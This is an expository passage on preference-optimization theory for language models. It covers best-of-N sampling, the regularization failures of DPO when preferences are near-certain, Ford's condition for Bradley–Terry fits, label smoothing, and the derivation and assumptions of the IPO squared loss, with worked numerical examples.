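Assume that the ranking has no ties and that there are so many possible responses that the same one practically never comes up twice. Let F(y) be the share of π_ref's responses that rank below y. The procedure returns y if one of the N draws is y and the other N − 1 all rank below it. The density of the result is therefore N·π_ref(y)·F(y)^(N−1), the form that Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, use. Since F^(N−1) = exp((N − 1)·log F), this is π_ref(y)·exp(g(y)/τ) up to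 a constant, with

g(y) = log F(y) and τ = 1/(N − 1).

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) make this connection to RLHF explicit in *BOND*. Best-of-2 corresponds to τ = 1 and best-of-5 to τ = 1/4, so drawing more samples has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

F(y) is the average win rate of y against π_ref, so here the logarithm comes after the averaging, whereas in ΨPO it comes before. For A and B above, the logarithm of the average win rate is −0.357 for A and −0.329 for B, which puts B ahead, while the average of the logarithms puts A ahead. An increasing function applied after the averaging changes the gaps between responses but never their order by average win rate. Zhang and Ranganath's condition on mixtures rules out such outer functions.

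By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) trains a model to pass a variant of the Turing test by maximizing the average log-probability of fooling it, and justifies this as a lower bound on the logarithm of the average probability. The bound is loose when the probabilities vary widely, and maximizing the bound then penalizes occasional obvious failures much more than maximizing the original objective would. The same inequality applies when *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira et al., 2024) estimates F(y) as the share of sampled opponents that rank below y. The paper shows that the logarithm of this estimate is too low on average, though the bias vanishes as the sample grows.

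With a strict ranking, each preference probability is 0 or 1, so applying a finite Ψ inside the average only shifts and rescales the identity score F(y), giving Ψ(0) + (Ψ(1) − Ψ(0))·F(y). The meaningful comparison is then between F and log F.

Gui and colleagues asked which policy has the highest win rate against π_ref at a given KL divergence. That policy is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(c·F(y)) for some constant c, which is the ΨPO optimum for the identity with μ = π_ref and τ = 1/c. Best-of-N comes close to this optimum, with a win rate of N/(N + 1) and a divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N. For N = 2, its win rate is 66.7% at a divergence of 0.193, compared with about 67.6% for the optimal policy at the same divergence. This gap of just under one percentage point is the largest for any N.

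Two policies with nearly equal win rates can still treat the worst responses very differently. At that same divergence, the optimal policy under the identity keeps the lowest-ranked responses at about 26% of their original probability and multiplies the probability of the highest-ranked by about 2.5. Best-of-2 almost entirely removes the lowest-ranked responses and only doubles the probability of the highest-ranked. Sessa and colleagues attribute this emphasis on avoiding bad responses to the concavity of the logarithm. They conjecture that this, together with the formula's use of reward rankings rather than reward sizes, makes best-of-N less prone to reward hacking.

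The assumption of endless distinct responses causes errors in small examples. If the blue-sky responses are ranked A, B, C and two are drawn from π_ref, the procedure returns C only if both draws are C, which has probability 0.3² = 9%. It returns A with probability 1 − 0.8² = 36% and B with the remaining 55%. Multiplying each reference probability by the share of responses that rank no higher instead gives 29% for A, 58% for B and 13% for C after normalization. The exact formula of Sessa and colleagues corrects for repeated draws with an extra factor between 1 and N. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the usual formula for the divergence can be badly wrong for the same reason. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69, while the formula gives 1.40 at N = 10 and keeps growing. Gui and colleagues consider the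 assumption mild for language models, where any single long response has a tiny probability.

Whether F or log F is a good choice also depends on how people will use the trained model. *InfAlign* (2024) compares transformations of the average win rate when a sampling procedure follows training. If the deployed system takes the best of four samples, a transformation tailored to best-of-N gives a better trade-off between win rate and divergence than either F or log F. If performance depends on the worst of four samples, a tailored transformation again does better than both, but log F beats F. This fits the difference between F and log F in the tails, since the worst of four samples depends mainly on how often the model produces a bad response.

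## Near-certain preferences and the loss of regularization

When Ψ is the logit, it grows without limit as a preference approaches certainty. As a result, if one response always wins, the KL penalty has no effect on the optimum, however large its coefficient τ is. This is Azar and colleagues' main objection to DPO.

### When one response always wins

In the earlier case, two responses, y1 and y2, are equally likely under both μ and π_ref. With the logit, π*(y1) = σ(logit(q)/τ), where q is the preference for y1. As q approaches 1, logit(q)/τ goes to infinity for any fixed τ > 0, so in the limit the policy never produces y2. Under Bradley–Terry, a preference of 1 requires an infinite reward gap, which no finite penalty can offset.

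With the identity, setting q = 1 in the earlier formula σ((q − ½)/τ) gives

π*(y1) = σ(0.5/τ).

This goes to 1 as τ goes to zero and to the reference value of 1/2 as τ grows, so τ still controls how far the policy moves from the reference. The table gives π*(y1) for three strong preferences. As before, τ for the identity is a quarter of τ for the logit.

| Preference for y1 | Logit, τ = 1 | Logit, τ = 4 | Logit, τ = 40 | Identity, τ = 1/4 | Identity, τ = 1 | Identity, τ = 10 |
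|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

Under the logit, the penalty weakens slowly as the preference for y1 approaches 1, but it has no effect at exactly 1. Even when only one rater in 10,000 prefers y2, a large τ keeps the policy close to π_ref. Each further tenfold drop in the share of raters who prefer y2 adds just 2.3/τ to the policy's log-odds. The failure at exactly 1 matters because training uses estimated preferences, and estimates of exactly 1 are common. It would matter little if it happened only when all possible raters agreed, since the policy would then drop only responses that nobody would choose.

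### A bound from the range of Ψ

The identity is safe here because it is bounded, and the same protection extends to every bounded Ψ. Let R = Ψ(1) − Ψ(0) be the range of Ψ. Every score is an average of values between Ψ(0) and Ψ(1), so two scores can differ by at most R. Since the log-ratio gap of the optimal policy equals the score difference divided by τ,

**no ratio π*(y)/π*(y') differs from its value under π_ref by more than a factor of exp(R/τ).**

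The same limit applies to the probability of a single response, which changes by a factor of exp(g(y)/τ)/Z. Z is an average of exp(g/τ) over responses, so it lies between the smallest and largest of those values. The KL divergence from π_ref is an average of the logarithms of these factors, so it cannot exceed R/τ. These bounds apply however extreme the preferences are and whether or not Bradley–Terry holds.

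The identity has range R = 1, so at τ = 1/4 the limit is a factor of e⁴, or about 55. The arcsine from the previous section has an infinite slope at 0 and 1, but its range is π ≈ 3.14, so at its matched strength of τ = 1/2 the limit is about 535. A steep slope near certainty therefore doesn't by itself make the penalty ineffective. A logit cut off at ±3 has a range of 6 and a limit of about 403 at τ = 1.

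The logarithm is bounded above but not below, so regularization can still fail. If a response always loses to even one opponent that μ can produce, its score is minus infinity and the optimal policy gives it zero probability at every τ, even if it beats every other opponent.

A bound also limits how far training can correct a bad reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) derives this limit for IPO, whose loss pulls the log-ratio gap of each labelled pair towards 1/(2τ). If π_ref favours the losing response by more than 1/(2τ) in log probability, a policy with zero IPO loss still favours it. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5. Suppose both responses have 200 tokens and π_ref's log probability per token is on average 0.03 lower for the better response. The total difference is 6, so IPO can reach its target on this pair and still leave the worse response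 2.7 times as likely as the better one.

### Few labels are enough for false certainty

Suppose that 80% of raters prefer y to y'. If a developer collects three labels, the chance that all three favour y is 0.8³, or about 51%. The estimated preference is then 1, and the optimal policy for that estimate gives y' zero probability at every τ. There is also a 0.8% chance that all three labels favour y', in which case the policy gives the better response zero probability. It takes 21 labels on the same pair to bring the chance of a unanimous vote for y below 1%, or 90 labels if 95% of raters prefer y.

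Few datasets have that many labels per pair. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, note that some public preference datasets contain two responses and one label for each prompt. With a single label, the observed preference is always 0 or 1, and if the true preference is 0.8, the label favors the worse response 20% of the time. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) also describes how a single recorded comparison suggests a preference of 1, which makes DPO overfit however strong the penalty is.

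If all labels on a pair favour the same response, the DPO loss on that pair is −log σ(τρ), where ρ is the log-ratio gap. This loss keeps falling as ρ increases. A larger τ changes how quickly it falls but doesn't give it a minimum. The squared IPO loss does have a minimum, at ρ = 1/(2τ).

### The three-response experiments

Azar and colleagues checked the argument by training a policy that was a softmax over three numbers, one for each of the responses a, b and c. The dataset had one label for each pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. They trained the policy with DPO and IPO at several values of τ and repeated each run with 10 random seeds. Each run used Adam for 18,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine labels.

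DPO converged to always producing *a* at every τ tested, while IPO kept the policy from becoming deterministic when τ was large. IPO's result agrees with the exact optimum. If π_ref is uniform, the scores for these labels under the identity Ψ are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, so at τ = 1 the optimal policy assigns 45% to *a*, 32% to *b* and 23% to *c*. At τ = 0.1 it assigns 96% to *a*.

Results were very close across seeds, but little could vary with only three parameters and three labels. The experiment confirms where the minimum of each loss lies. It is less informative about ordinary training, because 18,000 steps is a very long run for such a small problem. Adam also divides each gradient by its recent size, which partly offsets the shrinking gradient of the DPO loss.

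In another of the paper's experiments, one response never wins. Azar and colleagues consider this case less disruptive but much more common, since a small dataset will contain many responses that raters saw only once. They argue that the policy should stay close to π_ref on such responses because the data contain so little information about them. They report that DPO drives the never-winning response's probability to zero at every τ, while IPO lowers it gradually as τ falls.

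The dataset printed for this experiment cannot produce that result. It contains two labels, one where a beats b and one where b beats a, and neither includes c. Both losses depend only on the log-ratio gap between a and b, so the parameter for c never receives a gradient. Because the two labels cancel, both losses are smallest when the gap is zero. Apart from noise from the random batches, a policy that starts at π_ref should stay there under either method.

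The paper's printed list of comparisons may be missing one. If we add a label in which b beats c, DPO gives c zero probability at every τ and leaves a and b balanced. IPO makes c less likely than b by a factor of exp(1/(2τ)), which gives c a probability of 23% at τ = 1 under a uniform π_ref. The paper describes this behaviour, which follows from the two losses regardless of what happened in the published run.

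### When the Bradley–Terry fit is finite

Preferences of 0 and 1 do not always make DPO ignore π_ref. Suppose the three labels instead form a cycle, with a beating b, b beating c, and c beating a. Azar and colleagues mention this dataset but report results only for the ranking. Every estimated preference is still 0 or 1, as in the ranking, yet DPO has a finite optimum. The three log-ratio gaps around the cycle must add to zero, so increasing one requires decreasing another. The loss is convex and symmetric in the gaps, so it is lowest when all three are zero. The optimal policy is therefore π_ref for every τ.

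The logit form of ΨPO is undefined on the same data, because each response's score would add plus infinity to minus infinity. DPO is equivalent to the logit form only under Bradley–Terry, which a cycle violates. So the unbounded logit explains the failure with two responses, but we can't use it to determine when DPO fails with more.

Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, credit Ford with finding in 1957 the exact condition for the estimated probabilities to stay strictly between 0 and 1. However we split the responses into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. The fitted score gap between the groups is infinite if one group wins every comparison with the other, and it is not unique if the groups are never compared.

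*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates the condition as a property of a graph with an arrow from each response to every response it has beaten at least once. A unique finite fit exists exactly when we can follow arrows from any response to any other. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that comparisons can link all the responses without meeting this condition. The ranking does not meet it, even though raters compared every pair, because no arrow leads to a.

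When the condition fails, τ may still regularize part of the policy. Suppose a and b each win some of their comparisons with each other, and both always beat c. DPO then gives c zero probability at every τ, but the ratio of a's probability to b's stays finite and still depends on τ and π_ref.

Suppose a developer collects one label for each of the three pairs in the blue-sky example, with the preference probabilities given earlier. The labels form a cycle in 19% of datasets. In the other 81% they form a ranking, so Ford's condition fails and DPO trained to convergence always gives the top-ranked response. That response is B in 28% of all datasets and C, the mistaken explanation, in 7%. The condition fails in only 24% of datasets with three labels per pair, and in about 0.3% with ten.

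Those figures depend on comparing the same few responses repeatedly. Preference datasets for language models often use fresh responses for every comparison, so each response appears in only one pair. The graph for a prompt then has one arrow and no path back, so Ford's condition fails for every prompt. Adding prompts or fresh pairs does not help. A finite fit requires several labels on the same pair, or comparisons of the same responses in different combinations, and in either case some of the results must conflict.

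A real network also shares its parameters across prompts, so raising the log-ratio gap on one pair may lower it on another. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* considers a simplified policy whose log-ratio gaps are linear in the parameters. IPO then becomes ordinary linear regression, with an explicit solution proportional to 1/(2τ) as long as the features are not redundant. DPO becomes logistic regression, which has no finite solution if some parameters rank every labelled pair correctly. Conflicts between prompts can therefore keep DPO's solution finite, as a preference cycle can, but only if the model is too limited to fit all the labels. This protection weakens as the model grows relative to the dataset.

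### Reward models and early stopping

RLHF fits its reward to the same labels, so it should in principle have the same problem. Azar and colleagues think it is more robust in practice because its reward model never reaches the optimum, where the reward gap is infinite. Developers regularize reward models, and the resulting underfit keeps the gap finite, so the KL penalty can still limit how far the policy moves. For example, with one label on a pair and a penalty of 0.05z² on the reward gap z, the fitted gap is about 1.6, which corresponds to a preference probability of 0.84. The second stage of RLHF at τ = 1 then multiplies the winner's odds over the loser by about 5 relative to π_ref. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so it lacks this protection.

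A developer can also restore the protection through reward model distillation, which means fitting a reward model first and then training the policy to reproduce its reward gaps. In *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024), this method performed about as well as DPO and IPO when the preference data were unbiased, and significantly better when they were biased. The second result suggests that a reward model can help in ways beyond giving the policy a bounded target.

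Another reply is that nobody trains DPO to convergence. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can limit the overfitting. The DPO loss on a single label starts at log 2 ≈ 0.69. If training stops when the loss has fallen to 0.1, then τρ has reached 2.25, so the log-ratio gap ρ is 2.25/τ. At a given loss, the gap is therefore inversely proportional to τ, as it is for IPO. A larger τ keeps a partly trained policy closer to π_ref, but it doesn't change the policy that training approaches in the limit.

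This fits the results of Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) in *C2-DPO*. When they trained a seven-billion-parameter language model with DPO, a larger τ led to a smaller KL divergence from the starting model. Hu, He and Wipf likewise attribute the influence of τ in practice to implicit constraints on training. The overfitting argument therefore concerns the minimum of the DPO loss, and a developer who stops training well short of it may see little of the problem. But the amount of regularization then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as τ.

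Relying on early stopping also weakens the theoretical case for DPO, though DPO may still work well under such constraints. That case rests on DPO's equivalence to RLHF, which assumes that the policy can be any distribution and that training reaches the optimum. Hu and colleagues prove that the two optima can differ when training is constrained, including by limits on training time or on the size of the weights. In a test with three responses, they added the same weight-decay penalty to DPO and to RLHF with the true reward. The two policies were almost identical without the penalty and moved considerably further apart as it increased.

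### Label smoothing

Label smoothing deals with false certainty directly. It treats each recorded win as 1 − ε of a win and ε of a loss, where ε is a small number chosen in advance. For a pair with one label, the DPO loss is then lowest when σ(τρ) = 1 − ε, so the log-ratio gap has a finite target:

ρ = log((1 − ε)/ε)/τ.

With 10% smoothing, the logarithm is 2.2, so the odds of the winner against the loser rise by a factor of 9 at τ = 1 and 3 at τ = 2.

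In ΨPO terms, smoothing replaces the preference probability q with ε + (1 − 2ε)q before applying the logit. This gives another transformation Ψ, which at ε = 0.1 runs from −2.2 to 2.2, a range of 4.4, so the general bound at τ = 1 is a factor of 81. It still gives extra weight to strong preferences, with a slope 2.8 times as large at q = 1 as at q = 1/2, but the weight no longer grows without limit. Smoothing also makes any set of responses linked by comparisons satisfy Ford's condition, because it adds a weak arrow in the opposite direction to every arrow in the graph.

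Asadi and colleagues show that IPO can be written as a method with smoothed labels, where the winner gets a label of σ(1/2), or about 0.62, and the loss is the squared error in log-odds. Part of this apparently heavy smoothing comes from the units of τ. If IPO uses a quarter of DPO's τ, its target for the log-ratio gap is 2/τ, where τ is DPO's value. This is also DPO's target with 12% smoothing. When every response appears in one pair with one label, the two methods therefore have the same optimal gaps, and any difference between them must come from how training approaches those gaps.

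Smoothing with a fixed ε gives the same target to a pair with one label and a pair with 100 unanimous labels, although the evidence for the second is far stronger. Adding one imaginary vote for each response would give estimates of 0.67 and 0.99. The target would then account for the number of labels, which neither a fixed ε nor a bounded Ψ can do.

### Regularization faults that IPO shares with DPO

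The bound exp(R/τ) applies to the optimum of the ΨPO objective, but training on labelled pairs imposes a weaker constraint. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the IPO and DPO losses constrain only the ratios between labelled responses. If π_ref gives two responses 20% each and τ = 1, IPO's target ratio is e^0.5, or 1.65. A policy that gives them 33% and 20% has zero loss, but so does one that gives them 0.033% and 0.020% and puts the rest of its probability on unlabelled responses.

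Asadi and colleagues connect this to the often observed tendency of DPO training to lower the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response. They show that the DPO loss also follows from a modified RLHF objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. This penalty can be negative, so the objective can reward lowering both probabilities. If some unlabelled response has at least as high a reward as a labelled one, the optimum of the modified objective gives the labelled response at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability. They propose adding a loss term that discourages the two probabilities from moving in the same direction.

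Hu, He and Wipf criticize how both methods use π_ref. They analyze a broad class of losses, including DPO and IPO, that depend on the policy only through how much it changes each response's probability relative to π_ref. They prove, under mild assumptions about the labels, that if π_ref is ideal on some prompts and poor on others, minimizing any loss in this class cannot improve the policy on the poor prompts without making it worse on the ideal ones. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) explains why this happens with DPO and IPO. The log-ratio gap is zero wherever the policy equals π_ref, regardless of the labels, and for almost any set of labels, moving the gap away from zero can reduce both losses.

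Suppose there are only two responses, y1 and y2, 60% of raters prefer y1, and π_ref already produces it 60% of the time. Setting Ψ to the logit with τ = 1 multiplies the odds of y1 by 1.5, which raises its probability to 69%. Setting Ψ to the identity with τ = 1/4 multiplies the odds by 1.49, which also gives 69%. If the ideal policy matches the proportions of raters, π_ref was already ideal and both methods made it worse.

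Hu, He and Wipf also object that as τ goes to zero, DPO and IPO both approach a policy that always gives the top response. They would like the policy to approach the proportions implied by the preferences instead. In their test the true proportions were 60%, 30% and 10%, and with τ = 0.00001 both methods put essentially all the probability on the first response. They do find that IPO has an advantage when every label is one-sided, because it still depends on τ, while the optimum of DPO becomes independent of π_ref.

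How serious these faults are depends on the goal of training. The ΨPO objective maximizes an average score, so for a small enough τ the policy should choose the top response. The objective also treats π_ref as a starting point to improve on and contains no information about which prompts π_ref already handles well. Hu, He and Wipf accept that the preferred limit may depend on the application. They object to the KL-regularized objective itself. No strictly increasing Ψ would answer this objection, because the optimum equals π_ref on a prompt only if all responses to that prompt have the same score. Their alternative losses are outside the ΨPO family and compare the policy's own choice probabilities, such as π(y1)/(π(y1) + π(y2)), with raters' preferences.

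## Identity preference optimization: derivation, loss and assumptions

When Ψ is the identity, the score g(y) is the average probability that y is preferred to a response drawn from μ. A developer could estimate this score with a separate model and then maximize it by reinforcement learning, but both steps take a lot of compute. IPO reaches the same optimum by minimizing a squared loss on labelled pairs.

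### From the solution to a squared loss

Write u(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so that the log-ratio gap between two responses is ρ(y, y') = u(y) − u(y'). The optimal policy satisfies, for every pair,

ρ(y, y') = (g(y) − g(y'))/τ.

Azar and colleagues treat this as a system of equations to solve for the policy. In the blue-sky example at τ = 1/4, the gap must be 0.37 for A over B and 0.77 for B over C. To solve all the equations together, they square the error in each one and average over pairs drawn from μ:

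L(π) = E_{y,y'∼μ}[(ρ(y, y') − (g(y) − g(y'))/τ)²].

L is never negative and is zero at the optimal policy π*. By Theorem 2 in the paper, L has no other local or global minimum if μ and π_ref have the same support (the set of responses with positive probability) and we consider only policies with that support.

The proof writes the policy as a softmax over one number s(y) per response. L is then a quadratic function of these numbers, and its curvature comes from the sum of μ(y)·μ(y')·(s(y) − s(y'))² over all pairs. The sum is zero only if all the s(y) are equal. L is therefore flat only in the direction that adds the same amount to every s(y), which doesn't change the softmax. L curves upwards in all other directions, so only one policy minimizes it. The result applies to policies with a free number for each response. A neural network's loss need not be convex in its weights, so training a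 network can still fail to reach the minimum.

### Replacing the averages by single labels

L contains average win probabilities, and a dataset contains only individual votes. Let I(y, y') be 1 if the rater prefers y and 0 otherwise. Azar and colleagues replace the difference between the two averages with this single label:

E[(ρ(y, y') − I(y, y')/τ)²].

Their Proposition 3 states that this expression equals L(π) plus a constant that doesn't depend on π, so the same π minimizes both. The equality is surprising because the replacement is wrong for individual pairs. For example, the label for A against B averages 0.6, while the difference in average win probability is 0.093.

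Expanding both squares shows why it works overall. The ρ² terms are identical, and the squared targets don't involve π, so it is enough to show that the products of ρ with the targets agree on average.

We first split the label term ρ·I into u(y)·I − u(y')·I. For a fixed y, the average of I over opponents and raters is g(y), so the first part averages to E[u(y)·g(y)]. For a fixed y', the other response wins with probability 1 − g(y'), so the second part averages to E[u(y')·(1 − g(y'))]. Since y and y' have the same distribution, we can rename y' as y in the second average. Subtracting it from the first gives E[u(y)·(2g(y) − 1)].

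The corresponding term in L is the average of (u(y) − u(y'))·(g(y) − g(y')). The products that involve only one response add up to 2E[u(y)·g(y)]. The mixed products contribute −2E[u(y)]·E[g(y)] because y and y' are independent. Two responses drawn from the same distribution each win half the time on average, so E[g(y)] = 1/2 and the total is again E[u(y)·(2g(y) − 1)].

In the example, the errors on single pairs cancel. Each pair appears in both orders equally often. A's label averages 0.6 when A comes first, and B's averages 0.4 when B comes first, so the best value of τρ for this pair alone is (0.6 − 0.4)/2 = 0.1.

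| Pair | Best τρ for the pair alone | Difference in average win probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.100 | 0.093 |
| B over C | 0.200 | 0.193 |
| A over C | 0.278 | 0.285 |

The policy has only one u(y) per response, so its gaps must add up. No policy can match the middle column, because 0.1 + 0.2 is not 0.278. Training instead finds the consistent set of gaps closest to that column in the least-squares sense. When μ generates the pairs, that set is the last column.

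### The final loss

Each recorded comparison supplies two terms, one with the winner first and a label of 1, and one with the loser first and a label of 0. Using both reduces the variance of the estimate. With ρ now the gap between the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l, their average is

½[(ρ − 1/τ)² + ρ²] = (ρ − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

The last term is constant, which leaves the IPO loss:

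**(ρ(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ))²**.

Training thus regresses the log-ratio gap towards 1/(2τ). If raters disagree about a pair, each vote for y moves the gap of y over y' towards 1/(2τ), and each vote for y' moves it towards −1/(2τ). With eight votes for y, two for y' and no other comparisons, the gap that minimizes the loss is (0.8 − 0.2)/(2τ) = 0.3/τ.

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, train with a simplified form of the loss. Multiplying the loss by τ, expanding it and dropping constants gives −ρ + τρ². They also drop the part of −ρ that comes from π_ref, which is constant. The first term falls at a fixed rate as the gap ρ widens, and the second is a penalty that grows with the square of the gap. In this form τ affects only the penalty, whereas in the original form the initial gradient is also proportional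 to 1/τ, so changing τ changes the size of the first training steps.

The table compares IPO at τ = 1/4 with DPO at the matched strength of τ = 1, for a pair with one label. IPO's target gap is 2. Each entry is the slope of the loss with respect to the gap, as a percentage of its starting value. A positive entry means the loss is increasing the gap.

| Log-ratio gap | IPO, τ = 1/4 | DPO, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
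| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 54% |
| 2 | 0% | 24% |
| 3 | −50% | 9% |
| 4 | −100% | 4% |

Suppose gradient descent acts directly on the gap, with step sizes chosen so that both methods move from 0 to 0.5 in the first step. Both reach about 0.88 after the second step. After ten steps the gap is 1.89 under IPO and 2.26 under DPO, and after 1,000 steps it is 2.00 under IPO and 6.9 under DPO. If the policy has only these two responses and started at 50–50, after 1,000 steps it gives the winner a probability of 88% under IPO and 99.9% under DPO. The gap keeps growing under DPO because the slope of the loss shrinks but never reaches zero, while IPO reverses any overshoot.

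A finite target can still be wrong. A gap of 2 multiplies the winner's odds by 7.4, but for A and B the ΨPO optimum at τ = 1/4 multiplies them by only 1.45. Proposition 3 concerns averages over many comparisons, which a pair labelled only once can't provide. Labels on such pairs are averaged only to the extent that the network treats similar responses alike. IPO doesn't detect mistaken labels, though it limits how far each one can move the policy.

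### Summing or averaging over tokens

A language model produces a response one token at a time, so log π(y) is the sum of the token log probabilities. The derivation requires this sum because π(y) in the ΨPO objective is the probability of the whole response. Some losses instead divide the sum by the number of tokens |y|, as ordinary fine-tuning does. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation lists IPO as a loss option, along with a separate logistic loss that is normalized by token count to counter length bias. SimPO also uses the average, which removes the need for a reference model, according to a comment in PyTorch's torchtune library.

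Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, work out what averaging does to the optimum for a general class of losses that includes IPO. Their construction normalizes π_ref for length, solves the usual regularized problem, and then reverses the normalization. With the identity score, the result satisfies

log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = |y|·(g(y)/τ − c),

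where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. The argument for Proposition 3 still works, since u(y)/|y| is also one number per response. But the loss now has a different minimum. If two responses have the same score and g(y)/τ − c is 0.01, the probability of a 100-token response rises by a factor of 2.7 and that of a 300-token response by a factor of 20. If the value is −0.01, the longer response loses much more. The sum gives both responses the same factor, whatever their length.

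Summing and averaging the token log-probabilities also require very different values of τ. At τ = 0.1, the target gap is 5. For two 100-token responses, a summed gap of 5 is an average difference of 0.05 per token, while an averaged gap of 5 is a difference of 5 per token, or 500 in total. With averaging, τ would have to be 10 to give the same total gap of 5. A value of τ copied from one implementation to another can therefore be wrong by a factor of about the response length.

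Grinsztajn and colleagues found a trade-off between response length and score in their experiments, so neither convention is better in every respect. The sum has the clearer theoretical justification, because only that version has the ΨPO solution as its optimum.

### Both responses must come from the same distribution

The proof of Proposition 3 uses independence to factor the mixed products and identical distributions to exchange the roles of y and y'. If a developer chooses which responses to pair, these assumptions can fail, and the wrong policy can minimize the loss.

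Suppose a beats b with probability 0.6, b beats c with probability 0.6, and c beats a with probability 0.9. Under a uniform μ, the average win probabilities are 0.4 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.6 for c, so the ΨPO optimum raises c the most. But if the developer compares only a with b and b with c, equally often, the IPO loss is lowest when a's gap over b and b's gap over c are both 0.1/τ, which raises a the most and c the least. More labels on those two pairs would only make the estimates of these gaps more precise, leaving the ranking reversed. Changing μ to match how often each response appears in the pairs doesn't remove the disagreement, since c still has the highest average win probability.

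The two responses in a pair are also not independent if someone samples several responses per prompt and keeps only the best and the worst for labelling. They are not identically distributed if one comes from a new model and the other from an old one. In both cases the loss can still be computed, and training may improve the model, but the policy that minimizes the loss may not optimize the ΨPO objective for any choice of μ.

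### Matching support

Theorem 2 can fail if π_ref produces responses that μ never does. In the earlier three-response example, where μ produces y1 and y2 half the time each and never y3, the loss fixes only the ratio of y1's probability to y2's. If y1 beats y2 with probability 0.8 and τ = 1/4, that ratio must be e^1.2, or about 3.3. A policy that gives y1, y2 and y3 probabilities of 51%, 15% and 33% has zero loss, and so does one that gives them 3%, 1% and 96%.

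The data don't contain enough information to find the ΨPO optimum, because no comparison involves y3. With a uniform π_ref, the optimal probability of y3 is 8% if it loses to both other responses 90% of the time, and 68% if it beats both 90% of the time. Any loss computed from the labels would be the same in both cases.

If μ instead produces responses that π_ref never produces, the log-ratio gap is undefined. Hu and colleagues avoid both problems by stating IPO with the opponent drawn from π_ref. Chen and colleagues assume that every response has positive probability under μ.

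For language models the supports usually match formally, because a softmax gives every string of tokens some probability, but this offers little protection. If μ produces a response once in a thousand draws, changing that response's probability by a factor of e relative to all the others raises L only about 0.002 above its minimum. A dataset of ordinary size may not even contain the response.

On a finite dataset, the IPO loss determines the policy completely if the comparisons link all the responses, directly or through other responses. It doesn't matter which response won each comparison, unlike in Ford's condition for a finite DPO solution. But if each response appears in only one pair, nothing links the pairs, and the loss doesn't determine the total probability of each pair.

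*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* objects to IPO because of this gap and proposes maximum preference optimization (MPO) instead. MPO treats each labelled pair as a choice between two actions. The policy picks y_w with probability π(y_w)/(π(y_w) + π(y_l)), and its reward is the preference probability of the response it picks. MPO uses importance sampling to estimate the gradient of the expected reward from a fixed dataset. Each action's weight is the policy's probability of choosing it divided by its probability in the data, which is 1/2 because every comparison yields a reward for both actions.

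MPO then replaces the KL penalty with the fine-tuning loss on the data that trained π_ref. This term depends on the probabilities of whole responses, so the policy can't shift probability to unlabelled text without increasing the loss. Training also no longer requires keeping π_ref in memory. However, the new term mainly penalizes a policy for giving low probability to responses that are common under π_ref, while the KL penalty in ΨPO penalizes it for giving high probability to responses that are rare under π_ref. MPO therefore doesn't recover the IPO optimum.

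The researchers first fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on data that included mathematics problems. Preference training on general conversations then lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 64.8% to 58.5% with IPO and 58.9% with DPO. MPO raised it to 67.1%. These results support the claim that IPO's penalty on pairs doesn't preserve unrelated abilities. They are weaker evidence for MPO's form of regularization, because MPO also keeps training on the earlier data, which includes mathematics. The paper warns that repeating this data could cause overfitting.

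### A policy class that contains the solution

The equivalence between the squared loss and the ΨPO objective also requires that the model can represent π*. If it can't, Proposition 3 still holds, since it applies to any policy for which the gaps are defined. But minimizing L then gives a least-squares fit weighted by μ, while the ΨPO objective favors the representable policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*).

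Suppose three responses are equally likely under π_ref, and the model can't distinguish y2 from y3, so it must give them equal probability. Relative to y1, the ideal gap is 1 for y2 and −2 for y3. If μ produces y1, y2 and y3 with probabilities 50%, 45% and 5%, the squared loss mostly reflects y2, and its minimum gives both responses a gap of 0.7. The ΨPO objective weights y2 and y3 equally, because the model must produce them equally often, so its optimum gives both a gap of −0.5. The two methods move the policy in opposite directions. They would agree in this example if μ matched π_ref, so a mismatch between the two distributions does more harm when the model is less flexible.

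### Online IPO

Calandriello and colleagues replace the fixed dataset with pairs sampled from the policy as it trains and labelled by a preference model. They use the same squared loss and treat the sampled pairs as fixed when computing the gradient, so the gradient ignores the policy's effect on which pairs appear. Both responses are sampled independently from the policy, so the sampling distribution has the same support as the policy. If the policy shifts probability towards responses that the original dataset didn't cover, those responses appear in the comparisons. The accuracy of their labels then depends on how well the preference model works on text unlike its training data.

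The preference model returns a probability instead of a single vote. Calandriello and colleagues weight the loss for each order of the pair by its probability, which changes the target from ±1/(2τ) to (p − 1/2)/τ. At τ = 1/4, a preference of 0.8 gives a target of 1.2, while single votes give targets of 2 or −2.

The comparison distribution is now the policy itself, so training stops at a policy that satisfies

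π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(p(y ≻ π)/τ),

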